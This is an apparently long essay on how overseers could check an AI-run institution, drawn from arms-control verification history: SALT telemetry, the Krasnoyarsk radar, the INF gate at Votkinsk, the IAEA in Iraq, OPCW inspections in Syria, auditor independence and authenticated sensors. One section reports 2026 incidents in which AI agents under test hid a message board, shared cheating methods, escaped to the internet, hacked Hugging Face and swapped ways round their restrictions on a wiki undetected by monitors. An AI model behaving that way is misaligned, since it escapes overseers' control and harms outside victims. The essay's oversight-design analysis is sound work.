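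The two sides argued for longer about radio signals. A missile on a test flight transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, which the other side can pick up. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry differed from an existing type's by more than 5 per cent. A photograph might show a missile's length, but analysts needed telemetry to work out how much it could carry.

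The Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry. SALT II permitted encryption except where it impeded verification, a pledge that the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* calls "somewhat loose". The exception was nearly useless because the Americans could not show that an encrypted signal contained relevant data without decrypting it. START I dropped the test of relevance. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the treaty required each side to share almost all the telemetry from its missile tests, along with any playback equipment and formatting details needed to interpret it.

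### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty also required each side to put new early-warning radars, which detect incoming missiles, on the edge of its territory and facing outward. This was meant to stop the radars from helping to defend the interior against missiles, according to a commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts can see from a photograph where a radar stands and which way it faces, though they may struggle to tell what it is for.

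In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan that included a large radar at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). The site was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, and the radar looked out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. An American satellite detected the radar in July 1983.

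The satellite found the radar nearly four years after the plan's approval, a delay the Los Angeles Times blamed on cloud and the long Arctic night. But the radar was still far from working, and the Soviets never finished it. Overseers who want to stop a breach before it does harm should compare the time they need to find it with the time the other side needs to complete it. By that measure the satellite found the radar early enough, though the Soviet government took another six years to agree that it was a breach.

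The Soviet Union said that the radar tracked objects in space. This was a clever answer because the treaty's agreed statements exempted large radars built for that purpose, so whether the limits on location applied depended on the radar's intended use. The answer also had some basis, since Soviet planners did give their early-warning radars the additional job of tracking satellites, as Podvig describes. But the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev did not accept it as a defence. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, he wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

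In September 1987 the Soviets let three Democratic congressmen, four staff members and two scientists visit the site for four hours. The Americans took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They reported that the radar was shoddily built, at least two years from completion and not a violation "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The State Department replied that nothing they had found changed its view. The visitors had learned something about the radar's capabilities, but the American complaint was about its location. According to Time's *Dueling Satellites*, the satellite pictures were already so detailed that the visit added little.

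In August 1988 a Soviet diplomat privately told his American counterpart that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The Soviets also offered to dismantle it if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Washington refused. Reagan's advisers disagreed over whether to declare a "material breach", which can entitle the injured side to suspend a treaty, and he left office without declaring one. But his administration had told the Soviets it would conclude no further strategic arms agreement until they resolved the violation, according to a second State Department *Editorial Note*.

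On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The photographs had already shown this in 1983. The Soviet government probably admitted it because it risked losing the next treaty and because its new leaders were willing to blame their predecessors.

Podvig describes the facility as an early-warning radar meant to close a gap in coverage to the north-east. American officials had feared, it now seems wrongly, that it would direct a nationwide missile defence. Thomas Cochran, a physicist on the 1987 visit, later concluded that it was "not a threat, although it is a violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. The United States correctly identified the breach even though it had probably misread the motive, as a bright-line limit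 should allow.

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that Shevardnadze also implied the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar. The claim was convenient for a politician, and Katayev's note shows that the truth was available inside the government by 1986. But if Shevardnadze was right, the civilians nominally in charge of the radar understood it less well than a foreign power that had photographed it from space. Overseers of an AI-run institution could easily be in the same position.

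### Who would own the satellites

The Americans could challenge the Soviet explanation because they had their own satellites. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined an Uppsala University database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The database contains 10 non-interference clauses and 7 bans on concealment, all in treaties between two parties.

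"All" is probably too strong. Krepon, an arms-control analyst, lists two multilateral treaties that protect national technical means: the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. The database may classify these provisions differently. Still, the clauses are much more common in treaties between two parties, because each side leaves the other's satellites alone so that its own will be left alone.

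A global security institution would upset this bargain. Most states have no reconnaissance satellites, and the few that do might hand them to the institution to save money or as proof of good faith. The overseers would then be watching the institution through its own satellites, and would have none of their own with which to retaliate if it blinded someone else's.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, faced a version of this problem in drafting a treaty. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to check that members were not training dangerous AI systems. Article X copies the ABM Treaty's three promises almost word for word and extends them to every member. It omits the ABM Treaty's exemption for existing construction practices,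 so a member could not defend a covered building by saying it had always built that way.

The draft also keeps the technical body from becoming the only observer. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort using their own intelligence agencies, and the body would have to give both everything it received, unfiltered. This check relies on their existing rivalry. If they colluded, or if one fell far behind, the other members would have little with which to check the account they were given. Satellites and interception would not catch every dangerous violation, so the draft adds protection for whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites.

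The founders of the invented institution could forbid members to transfer their satellites to it and require at least two governments that distrust each other to keep watching. This would be wasteful, since several agencies would photograph the same 40 sites, but the duplication protects the overseers.

The right to observe also should not depend on an agreement that can expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, along with its non-interference clause. Inspections had already stopped in 2020. Each government can still photograph the other's silos, submarines and bomber bases, and intercept signals from missile tests, though the other is allowed to encrypt them. Neither can look under a missile's nose cone to count the warheads. Krepon warned in 2010 that letting such treaties lapse would weaken the norm that protects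 satellites. He noted that a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests contains the same promises and renews itself every five years unless a party ends it. That treaty probably still applies, but it is a weak basis for protecting every satellite that monitors a nuclear force.

### Satellites for hire

Overseers could also buy satellite images. Companies have sold images sharp enough to show vehicles since about 2000, and some now photograph most of the Earth's land every day at lower resolution. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the Chinese desert. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists then found a second field near Hami. China had announced neither field. The builders had hidden the work in many of the holes under inflatable domes, but a regular grid of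 identical domes in an empty desert was easy to recognise.

These were undeclared facilities of the kind that limit C forbids, and private researchers found them without a government's help. But they depended on companies that answer to governments, and the United States has restricted commercial imagery in several ways:

- In October 2001, as it began bombing Afghanistan, it bought exclusive rights to the pictures that the leading commercial satellite was taking of the country. The arrangement lasted about two months.
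- A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel that were more detailed than those available from foreign companies. For more than 20 years this meant that objects smaller than about two metres did not show.
- In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that came through an American government system.

The government did all of this as a customer, regulator and account holder, without interfering with any satellite, and the ABM Treaty's wording would not obviously have covered it. A rich institution could do the same by buying every picture of the territory named in limit A.

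American regulators relaxed the limit on images of Israel to 40 centimetres in 2020 because foreign companies were already selling sharper ones. Overseers should therefore buy images from companies in several countries, preferably companies that do not take orders from the same government, and keep their own copies in case a supplier later withdraws its images.

### How the AI breaches of 2026 came to light

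AI systems can break rules without moving anything a satellite could photograph. But several breaches in 2026 left traces on other people's computers, and some of those people noticed before the developer did.

In spring 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents set up a hidden message board, shared ways to cheat and eventually reached the internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, staff spotted that escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later and nobody at OpenAI noticed. They went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that unknown AI models had hacked it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. (METR and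 Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated afterwards.)

Outsiders found another case by searching the web. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, discovered more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Agents had been using the site since May to exchange ways around their restrictions, and had set up backup pages when moderators began deleting posts. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reported that OpenAI had known for weeks without telling the public.

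Von Arx and Byrd had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to infer whose agents these were. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, and much of the traffic in public server logs came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. But anyone can choose such a name, and Microsoft has many other customers. The content of the posts is better evidence that AI agents wrote them than that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The reporters who surveyed airstrikes in Iraq had the same difficulty working out who was responsible for bomb craters.

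TNW concludes that the monitoring systems failed and that outsiders with a search engine did better. This may be unfair as a general comparison, because a company has little reason to publicise a breach that its software stopped in the first minute, and so the known cases over-represent failures. Outsiders can also find only what is visible from outside, and even a victim may not notice a breach. The Australian government learned months afterwards, from OpenAI, that agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

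A victim or a stranger with their own evidence can contradict a security institution, or make it speak sooner than it would have chosen. To use that evidence, overseers need a place for people to report it and enough staff to follow up on the reports.

### Watching for breaches of limits A and C

Outside observation suits limit A, the ban on armed units inside the named territory, but it works better the longer the units stay. Suppose a satellite photographs the only road once a day, and a convoy needs six hours to cross. If the institution does not know when the satellite passes, the overseers have a 25 per cent chance of catching the convoy, and less if there is cloud. But satellite orbits are predictable, so a careful planner could send the convoy between passes every time. If units camp in the territory for a month, the overseers will have about 15 clear pictures of the camp even if cloud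 spoils half of them.

Satellites would therefore deter an occupation much better than a night raid. For raids, the overseers would rely on residents with telephones, and the ABM Treaty's promises would have to protect them too. The founders could write:

*The institution may not jam, damage, buy up or restrict the instruments, images or communications that anyone uses to observe its compliance. It may not punish people for reporting what they saw. It may not cover or disguise its units or buildings so as to impede a check, except under the roofs listed at its founding.*

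A ban on camouflage would help enemies, who buy satellite pictures too, and a resident's photograph of a patrol outside the territory could get people killed. The founders could limit the ban to the territory and its approaches, where the institution should not keep armed units anyway.

Limit C, the ban on facilities outside the declared list of 40, is harder to check from above. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a ten-storey structure in the Siberian forest, and the Yumen silos stood in open desert, but a hidden 41st site could be a rented warehouse in a city. Searching cities is expensive. In planning for SALT, the reconnaissance office estimated that searching built-up areas for mobile missile defences twice every six months could require launching two more HEXAGON satellites a year, at a cost of $96 million.

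Software now does much of the searching, but it leaves some buildings unexplained. Suppose it compares this year's pictures with last year's and flags 2,000 new buildings with high fences and large antennas. Planning records and telephone calls explain 1,950 of them. The other 50 may include site 41, or they may all be warehouses whose owners haven't responded to inquiries. More photographs of the roofs won't settle the question because they don't show who works inside.

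Even if the overseers identify a building as the institution's, they could still face six years of argument about what it is for. The founders can prevent some of that by making Limit C cover any building that the institution owns, rents or staffs, whatever its purpose, so that the institution can't exempt a building by calling it a weather station. They can also allow the overseers to enter a suspected building if the institution has not accounted for it by a set deadline, such as ten days.

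## Inspectors with their own right of entry

Overseers who enter an unexplained building after ten days may still learn little. The institution could choose the hour of the visit, sit in on every conversation and keep the only copy of the notes. Inspectors need several rights to prevent this, and the lack of any one can spoil a visit:

- Choosing the place and time. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq went to the buildings that Iraq had declared and missed a weapons programme in the others.
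- Giving short notice. Staff who get an hour's warning can empty a hangar of drones.
- Speaking to staff in private. Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, reported in January 2003 that the scientists they had asked to interview would talk only with an Iraqi official present.
- Taking samples and copies away. A body that keeps the evidence can remove it later, as the CIA did in 2010.
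- Publishing the findings. The administration has kept the surveillance court's opinion of March 2026 secret.
- Owing their appointment and pay to someone else. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who passed most of the plants that broke the rules.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee lacked two of these rights when it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. The CIA made the committee's staff read its documents in a building the agency leased, on computers it supplied. Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate in 2014 that the CIA had removed about 900 documents or pages in 2010, after handing them over. The agency's own inspector general later found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the staff's part of the network. The committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages in 2012. The public received a redacted summary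 two years later, and the full report is still secret.

### The gate at Votkinsk

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, each side opened missile shelters for the other's satellites and allowed inspectors at factory gates. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one of the banned types, the SS-20, at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant near the Urals. It still assembled a permitted long-range missile there, and one stage of that missile looked like a stage of the SS-20. Satellite images could not show which missile was in a closed railway wagon, so the United States wanted inspectors at the plant's exit.

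The treaty text, in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant for as long as 13 years. Any vehicle big enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through one gate, with one road and one rail line no more than 50 metres apart. The plant could have two other exits, and sensors watched those. At the main gate the inspectors worked in steps:

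1. The plant declared any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile, and said whether it held a missile of that size.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle. They had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If the vehicle was big enough but supposedly held no such missile, they could look inside. If they found a large covered object, the plant had to prove that it was not a banned missile.
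4. If the plant declared a permitted missile, the inspectors measured its container from outside and could use equipment that made an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could have a container opened.

This procedure put the burden of proof on the plant, so the inspectors did not have to show that a suspicious crate held a missile. The inspectors installed their own instruments, and the Soviets had promised not to interfere with them. The United States paid for the inspectors' food and lodging.

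The Soviet Union received the same right at a Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) reports that thirty Soviet inspectors moved there in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The United States had no plant like Votkinsk, so the treaty let the Soviets watch this one instead. They probably learned much less there than the Americans did at Votkinsk, but equal treatment may have made the arrangement easier for Moscow to accept.

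Each side could also make 185 short-notice inspections over the 13 years, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not name the site until 4 to 24 hours after the team landed. The host then had one hour to stop any treaty-limited missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

These inspectors lacked several of the rights listed above. The host could object to people on the other side's list of inspectors. Its escorts took the photographs, using the inspectors' cameras, and each side kept a print. Inspectors asked their questions through the escorts and could not disclose what they learned without their own government's permission. The disclosure rule restricted only the individual inspectors, so Washington could still publish findings that embarrassed Moscow.

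The short-notice inspections covered only sites that a side had declared. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it held SS-23 missiles, another banned type. The Soviet Union had supplied them and left them out of its treaty data. It said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. Inspectors at Votkinsk or at declared Soviet bases could not have found these missiles.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

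The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the agency began by following particular items, mostly research reactors and the fuel that other countries had supplied for them. If the fuel was still at the reactor, inspectors could conclude that nobody had diverted it. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty extended the checks to all of a member's nuclear material, but inspectors still spent their time confirming the accounts at declared facilities.

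Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and generally found the declared fuel in order. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. The government was also building large enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and it had declared none of this work. Inspectors on a routine visit had no right to enter the other buildings. The agency had the legal power to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site. It also had little access to satellite pictures or intelligence that might have helped it decide where to look.

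The inspectors' powers changed after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council required Iraq in April 1991 to let them go anywhere. That June, Iraqi guards near Fallujah fired warning shots as inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying equipment from the enrichment programme. In September another team found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building and refused to give them back, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days. The right to keep copies was important to the inspectors because a government can move equipment overnight but can't easily explain its own plans for a bomb.

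The IAEA could not expect other countries to accept the powers imposed on a defeated Iraq. It began a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which ended in May 1997 when its board approved the Model Additional Protocol (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, *IAEA Safeguards*, 2019). A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make parts for enrichment machines, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter any of those buildings at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, which can reveal enrichment because the process releases particles that are hard to clean up completely.

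Under these rules Iraq would have had to account for the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and an inspector could have asked to enter one the same afternoon. Tarmiya would have been harder to find. The protocol lets the agency request samples from any location it specifies, but somebody must first suspect the location. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline to sign it. Rockwood and colleagues describe renewed challenges to the IAEA's authority to check completeness as well as correctness, and to its use of special inspections. (North Korea refused one in 1993.)

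### Challenge inspections and managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any suspected place in another member's territory, declared or not. That member has no right to refuse. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out the inspection.

The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The OPCW tells the host country which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The host must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their landing and let them inside within 108. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can check the exits once they arrive.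 Up to five days may therefore pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Traces of nerve agent in soil or concrete will often survive that long, but drones could be moved to another country in that time.

Once the inspectors are in, the host can use managed access to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can put away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It can insist that they test samples only for the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. For example, if inspectors suspected a missile factory of storing nerve agent, the factory could drape sheets over the guidance systems while they took samples from the drains. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room isn't being used for chemical weapons.

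States practised these procedures before the convention took effect, and the OPCW has run exercises since, but no state has ever requested a real challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't use the right when a great power backs the suspected violator. But that power cannot block an inspection alone, because stopping one takes the votes of 31 of the 41 council members. For the explanation to hold, it would have to deter the accuser in another way, such as by threatening to retaliate.

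States probably have other reasons for not requesting a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify its request. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if it used the five days to remove evidence. States also have softer options, such as asking for clarification or arranging a voluntary visit. In 2013 the council decided that the OPCW could inspect any site in Syria that a member state named as part of the chemical weapons programme, so a formal challenge there would have added little. Inspectors had this broad right of entry for more than a decade and still missed a large part of what was there.

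### What Syria had left out

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. But its inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. By May 2026 they had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

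Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected places the following March. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information pointing to more than 100 others. By late May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. They thought Syria might have been required to declare at least four of the locations. In August 2025 they sampled decaying buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. They sampled the barrels again the following January and found a second agent.

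The largest discovery came in May 2026, when a team found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents at undeclared locations in Syria's northern coastal and central areas. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's envoy put the total at more than 70 rockets and bombs, a figure that Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* attributes only to the Syrian side. In June the new government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

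In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen Syria destroy since 2014. Defence24 points out that these were empty casings. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in early November another team identified equipment that had probably been used to produce or deploy chemical weapons.

Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said in May that the findings confirmed what his staff had said since 2014, that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead them, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The delegate of Russia, Assad's former ally, told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly, UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported. Syria's new rulers have reasons to blame the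 old ones, and they supplied many of the documents. But the inspectors found bombs and rockets at the sites, and OPCW-designated laboratories analysed the barrel samples taken in January. Russia's complaint is therefore stronger on who was responsible than on whether the weapons existed.

The inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They could compare its figures with one another, take samples at sites they could reach and notice that Syria kept changing its account. But they could seldom tell from this where the missing material was. After the change of government, they gained access to witnesses, archives and previously closed sites. Overseers of an institution run largely by AI might have fewer witnesses, because fewer people would work there.

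Finding a weapon also does not secure it. Syria's army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW. In March 2026 threats forced the inspectors to leave the country, and they did not resume work there until the spring.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

An inspector with full right of entry may still write a false report if the inspected body can withhold the next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else hires the auditor. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a pollution audit every year. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

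The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose one. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then measured the pollution again at a random 20 per cent of the places where auditors had taken readings. In the second year auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

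Under the old rules, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it was over it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

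The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the plants differed). The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Better reports led to these cuts because the regulator was already willing to act against extreme violations.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so its results cannot show how much random assignment, central pay and repeat checks each contributed to the improvement. It also concerned something that a second engineer could measure a few weeks later. Overseers could easily copy it for limit B, the cap of 500 armed drones, by assigning inspectors to the 40 sites by lottery, paying them from a fund the institution does not control, and sending a second team to eight of the sites. Repeat checks would be less useful for limit A if the armed units had left the territory by the time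 the second team arrived.

### Searching the agency's own files

Inspectors of an intelligence agency need access to its computers more than to its buildings. Norway's parliament elects a seven-member committee, the EOS Committee, to oversee the intelligence and security services. The committee's staff can search the services' electronic records themselves instead of asking for particular files. This does not cover some especially sensitive material in the foreign intelligence service, such as the identities of its sources. The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, also has direct access to the systems of both the civilian and military services.

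A search of this kind can turn up things that the overseers did not know to ask for. It also gives the agency less opportunity to choose which documents they see or to learn from each request what they are looking for. (An agency that logs their searches could still learn this.)

In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, had to ask the FBI for records. A 1978 law entitled inspectors general to all of their agency's records, and until 2010 the FBI generally handed them over. After that, FBI lawyers reviewed the files first and withheld material they believed other laws protected, including grand jury testimony, wiretaps and credit reports. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general from 2012, told Congress that the reviews caused long delays. Senior Justice Department officials repeatedly gave him permission to see what he needed, but this left him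 dependent on the leaders of the department he was investigating.

In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely supported the FBI. Congress reversed the result with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law in December 2016. Inspectors general may now see all their agency's records unless an act of Congress expressly restricts access by inspectors general. The earlier statute had also seemed to give them access to all records, and restoring that access took six years. The Norwegian and Dutch arrangements are less open to this tactic because the overseers do not need the agency's lawyers to release each file. An agency could still cut off access, but the overseers would notice at once.

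Direct access also has limits. In the dispute over Section 702, it would have revealed the unlogged searches only if the overseers had examined the tools as well as the logs. Overseers in Norway, the Netherlands and elsewhere cannot freely publish the secrets they read. An overseer with a right to see every file can still be dismissed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in other departments and agencies.

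An intelligence agency may also investigate its inspectors. In 1996 Norwegians learned that their surveillance police had sought East German files on Berge Furre, a historian and former politician, while he was on the commission investigating the police's unlawful surveillance of political groups. The head of the service resigned. Overseers of limit E would need to store their notes and hold their conversations on equipment the institution had never handled.

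### Inspecting for limits B and C

The founders would have to decide whom to send. In the Uppsala database, treaties between two states have the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Russia's reaction to the discoveries in Syria suggests that some governments will still try to dismiss them.

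The invented institution has no equal that could inspect it in return, so its founders would need a permanent inspectorate. They could also let the two rival governments that keep their own satellites send an observer with each inspection team. Staffing the inspectorate would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The institution could therefore offer a troublesome inspector a much better-paid job. The founders could ban inspectors from working for the institution for five years after they leave the inspectorate, but this would make recruitment harder still.

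To check limit B, the overseers could begin at the factory that makes the drones. Suppose they count the institution's armed drones in January and find 470. Over the next six months, their inspectors at the factory gate record 60 new ones leaving for the institution, and other inspectors examine the wrecks of 15 that crashed. The institution should then have 515. If its July declaration lists 485, it must account for the other 30, for example by producing more wrecks, or the overseers will conclude that it has broken the limit. This works only if the January count was complete and the inspectors watch every factory that supplies the drones.

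Inspectors will also need to count the drones at each site. The INF Treaty gave the host an hour to stop missiles from leaving, which was reasonable for large missiles on lorries, but a drone could reach another site in that hour. If one team visited the 40 sites in turn, the institution could move its surplus drones to sites the team had already checked. Inspecting every site on the same morning would prevent most of this. With teams of ten, as in the INF Treaty, that would take 400 inspectors, about four times as many as the OPCW has. Teams of two would need only 80 people, and could probably do the count if most sites hold a dozen drones in one hangar.

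For limit C, the ban on undeclared facilities, a missed ten-day deadline would automatically give inspectors the right to enter a suspected building, so no government would have to make an accusation, as it must to start a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings should trigger some inspections automatically for the same reason. Of the 50 unexplained buildings in the earlier example, at least 49 would belong to somebody else, and their owners would have a fair claim to privacy. The overseers could ask an independent judge to approve each entry and then use managed access. A furniture importer could cover its order books, since the inspectors only need to know whether the institution owns, rents or staffs the building. They could look for the institution's equipment, read the lease and ask the workers in private who pays them.

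If site 41 is real, the ten days would also give its staff time to move out. The overseers should therefore start watching the doors from the street before they send the first inquiry, and record every lorry that leaves.

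## Instruments and data the institution does not hold

An inspection ends when the inspectors go home, and the lorries can come back that night. An instrument can stay and keep watching, but it stands on ground that the inspected side controls. Suppose the overseers of the invented institution buy a camera for the drone hangar at site 12. Owning the camera helps them very little until they can answer five questions:

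- Who built it? The builder could have left a way to alter the pictures.
- Who powers it? A power cut of one hour is long enough to move 30 drones.
- Who can touch it? A technician could hang a photograph of a half-empty hangar in front of the lens.
- Who receives its data first? Whoever does can edit the pictures, delay them or lose them.
- Who can switch it off?

### A seismometer in someone else's ground

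Researchers first worked on these questions for nuclear tests. Underground explosions shake the earth, and a nearby seismometer can detect smaller ones than a seismometer on another continent can. During talks on a complete test ban from 1977 to 1980, the Soviet Union accepted in principle that unmanned seismic stations could be placed on its territory and send data to the United States.

Both governments had reasons to distrust such a station. The Americans feared that Soviet technicians would replace the recording of a test with one from a quiet day. The Soviets feared that the station would also send out military secrets. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Soviet officials had long regarded attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as close to espionage.

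The overseers need authentication, which is assurance that data come unaltered from a working instrument. The inspected side needs certification, which is assurance that the instrument collects and sends only what the parties agreed to.

If the station uses ordinary encryption, the Soviets can't alter its data, but they can't read them either. If the Americans hand over the key, the Soviets can read the data but also forge them, because the same key encrypts and decrypts. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a proposed compromise in which the Soviets would record everything and receive each month's key at the end of the month. Officials apparently found a month too long to wait, and exchanging keys more often would have created other risks.

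Adleman and Rivest's solution used public-key cryptography, which was then two years old. It works with a pair of keys, and nobody can practically work out the secret key from the public one. A footnote says that the scheme may be due to Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons. It has four steps:

1. The Americans generate a pair of keys and seal the secret one inside the seismometer.
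2. They give the public key to the Soviets.
3. The seismometer encodes every reading with the secret key and transmits it.
4. Both governments decode the transmission with the public key. The Soviets can see that it contains only seismic data, but they can't write a false reading.

Suppose, for example, that the secret key is 7, the public key is 3, and both are used with 33, the product of the primes 3 and 11. (The keys make a pair because 7 × 3 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.) To send the reading 4, the seismometer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, which is 16. Anyone with the public key can raise 16 to the power of 3, divide by 33 and get back 4 as the remainder. To fake a reading of 2, the Soviets would have to transmit 29, which they need the secret key to calculate. With a number as small as 33 they could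 find the secret key in seconds, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

A forger could still transmit random numbers, since each would decode to something. To guard against this, every message includes an agreed pattern. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), each message is a 48-digit binary reading followed by 16 zeros, so a random forgery would pass about once in 65,000 attempts.

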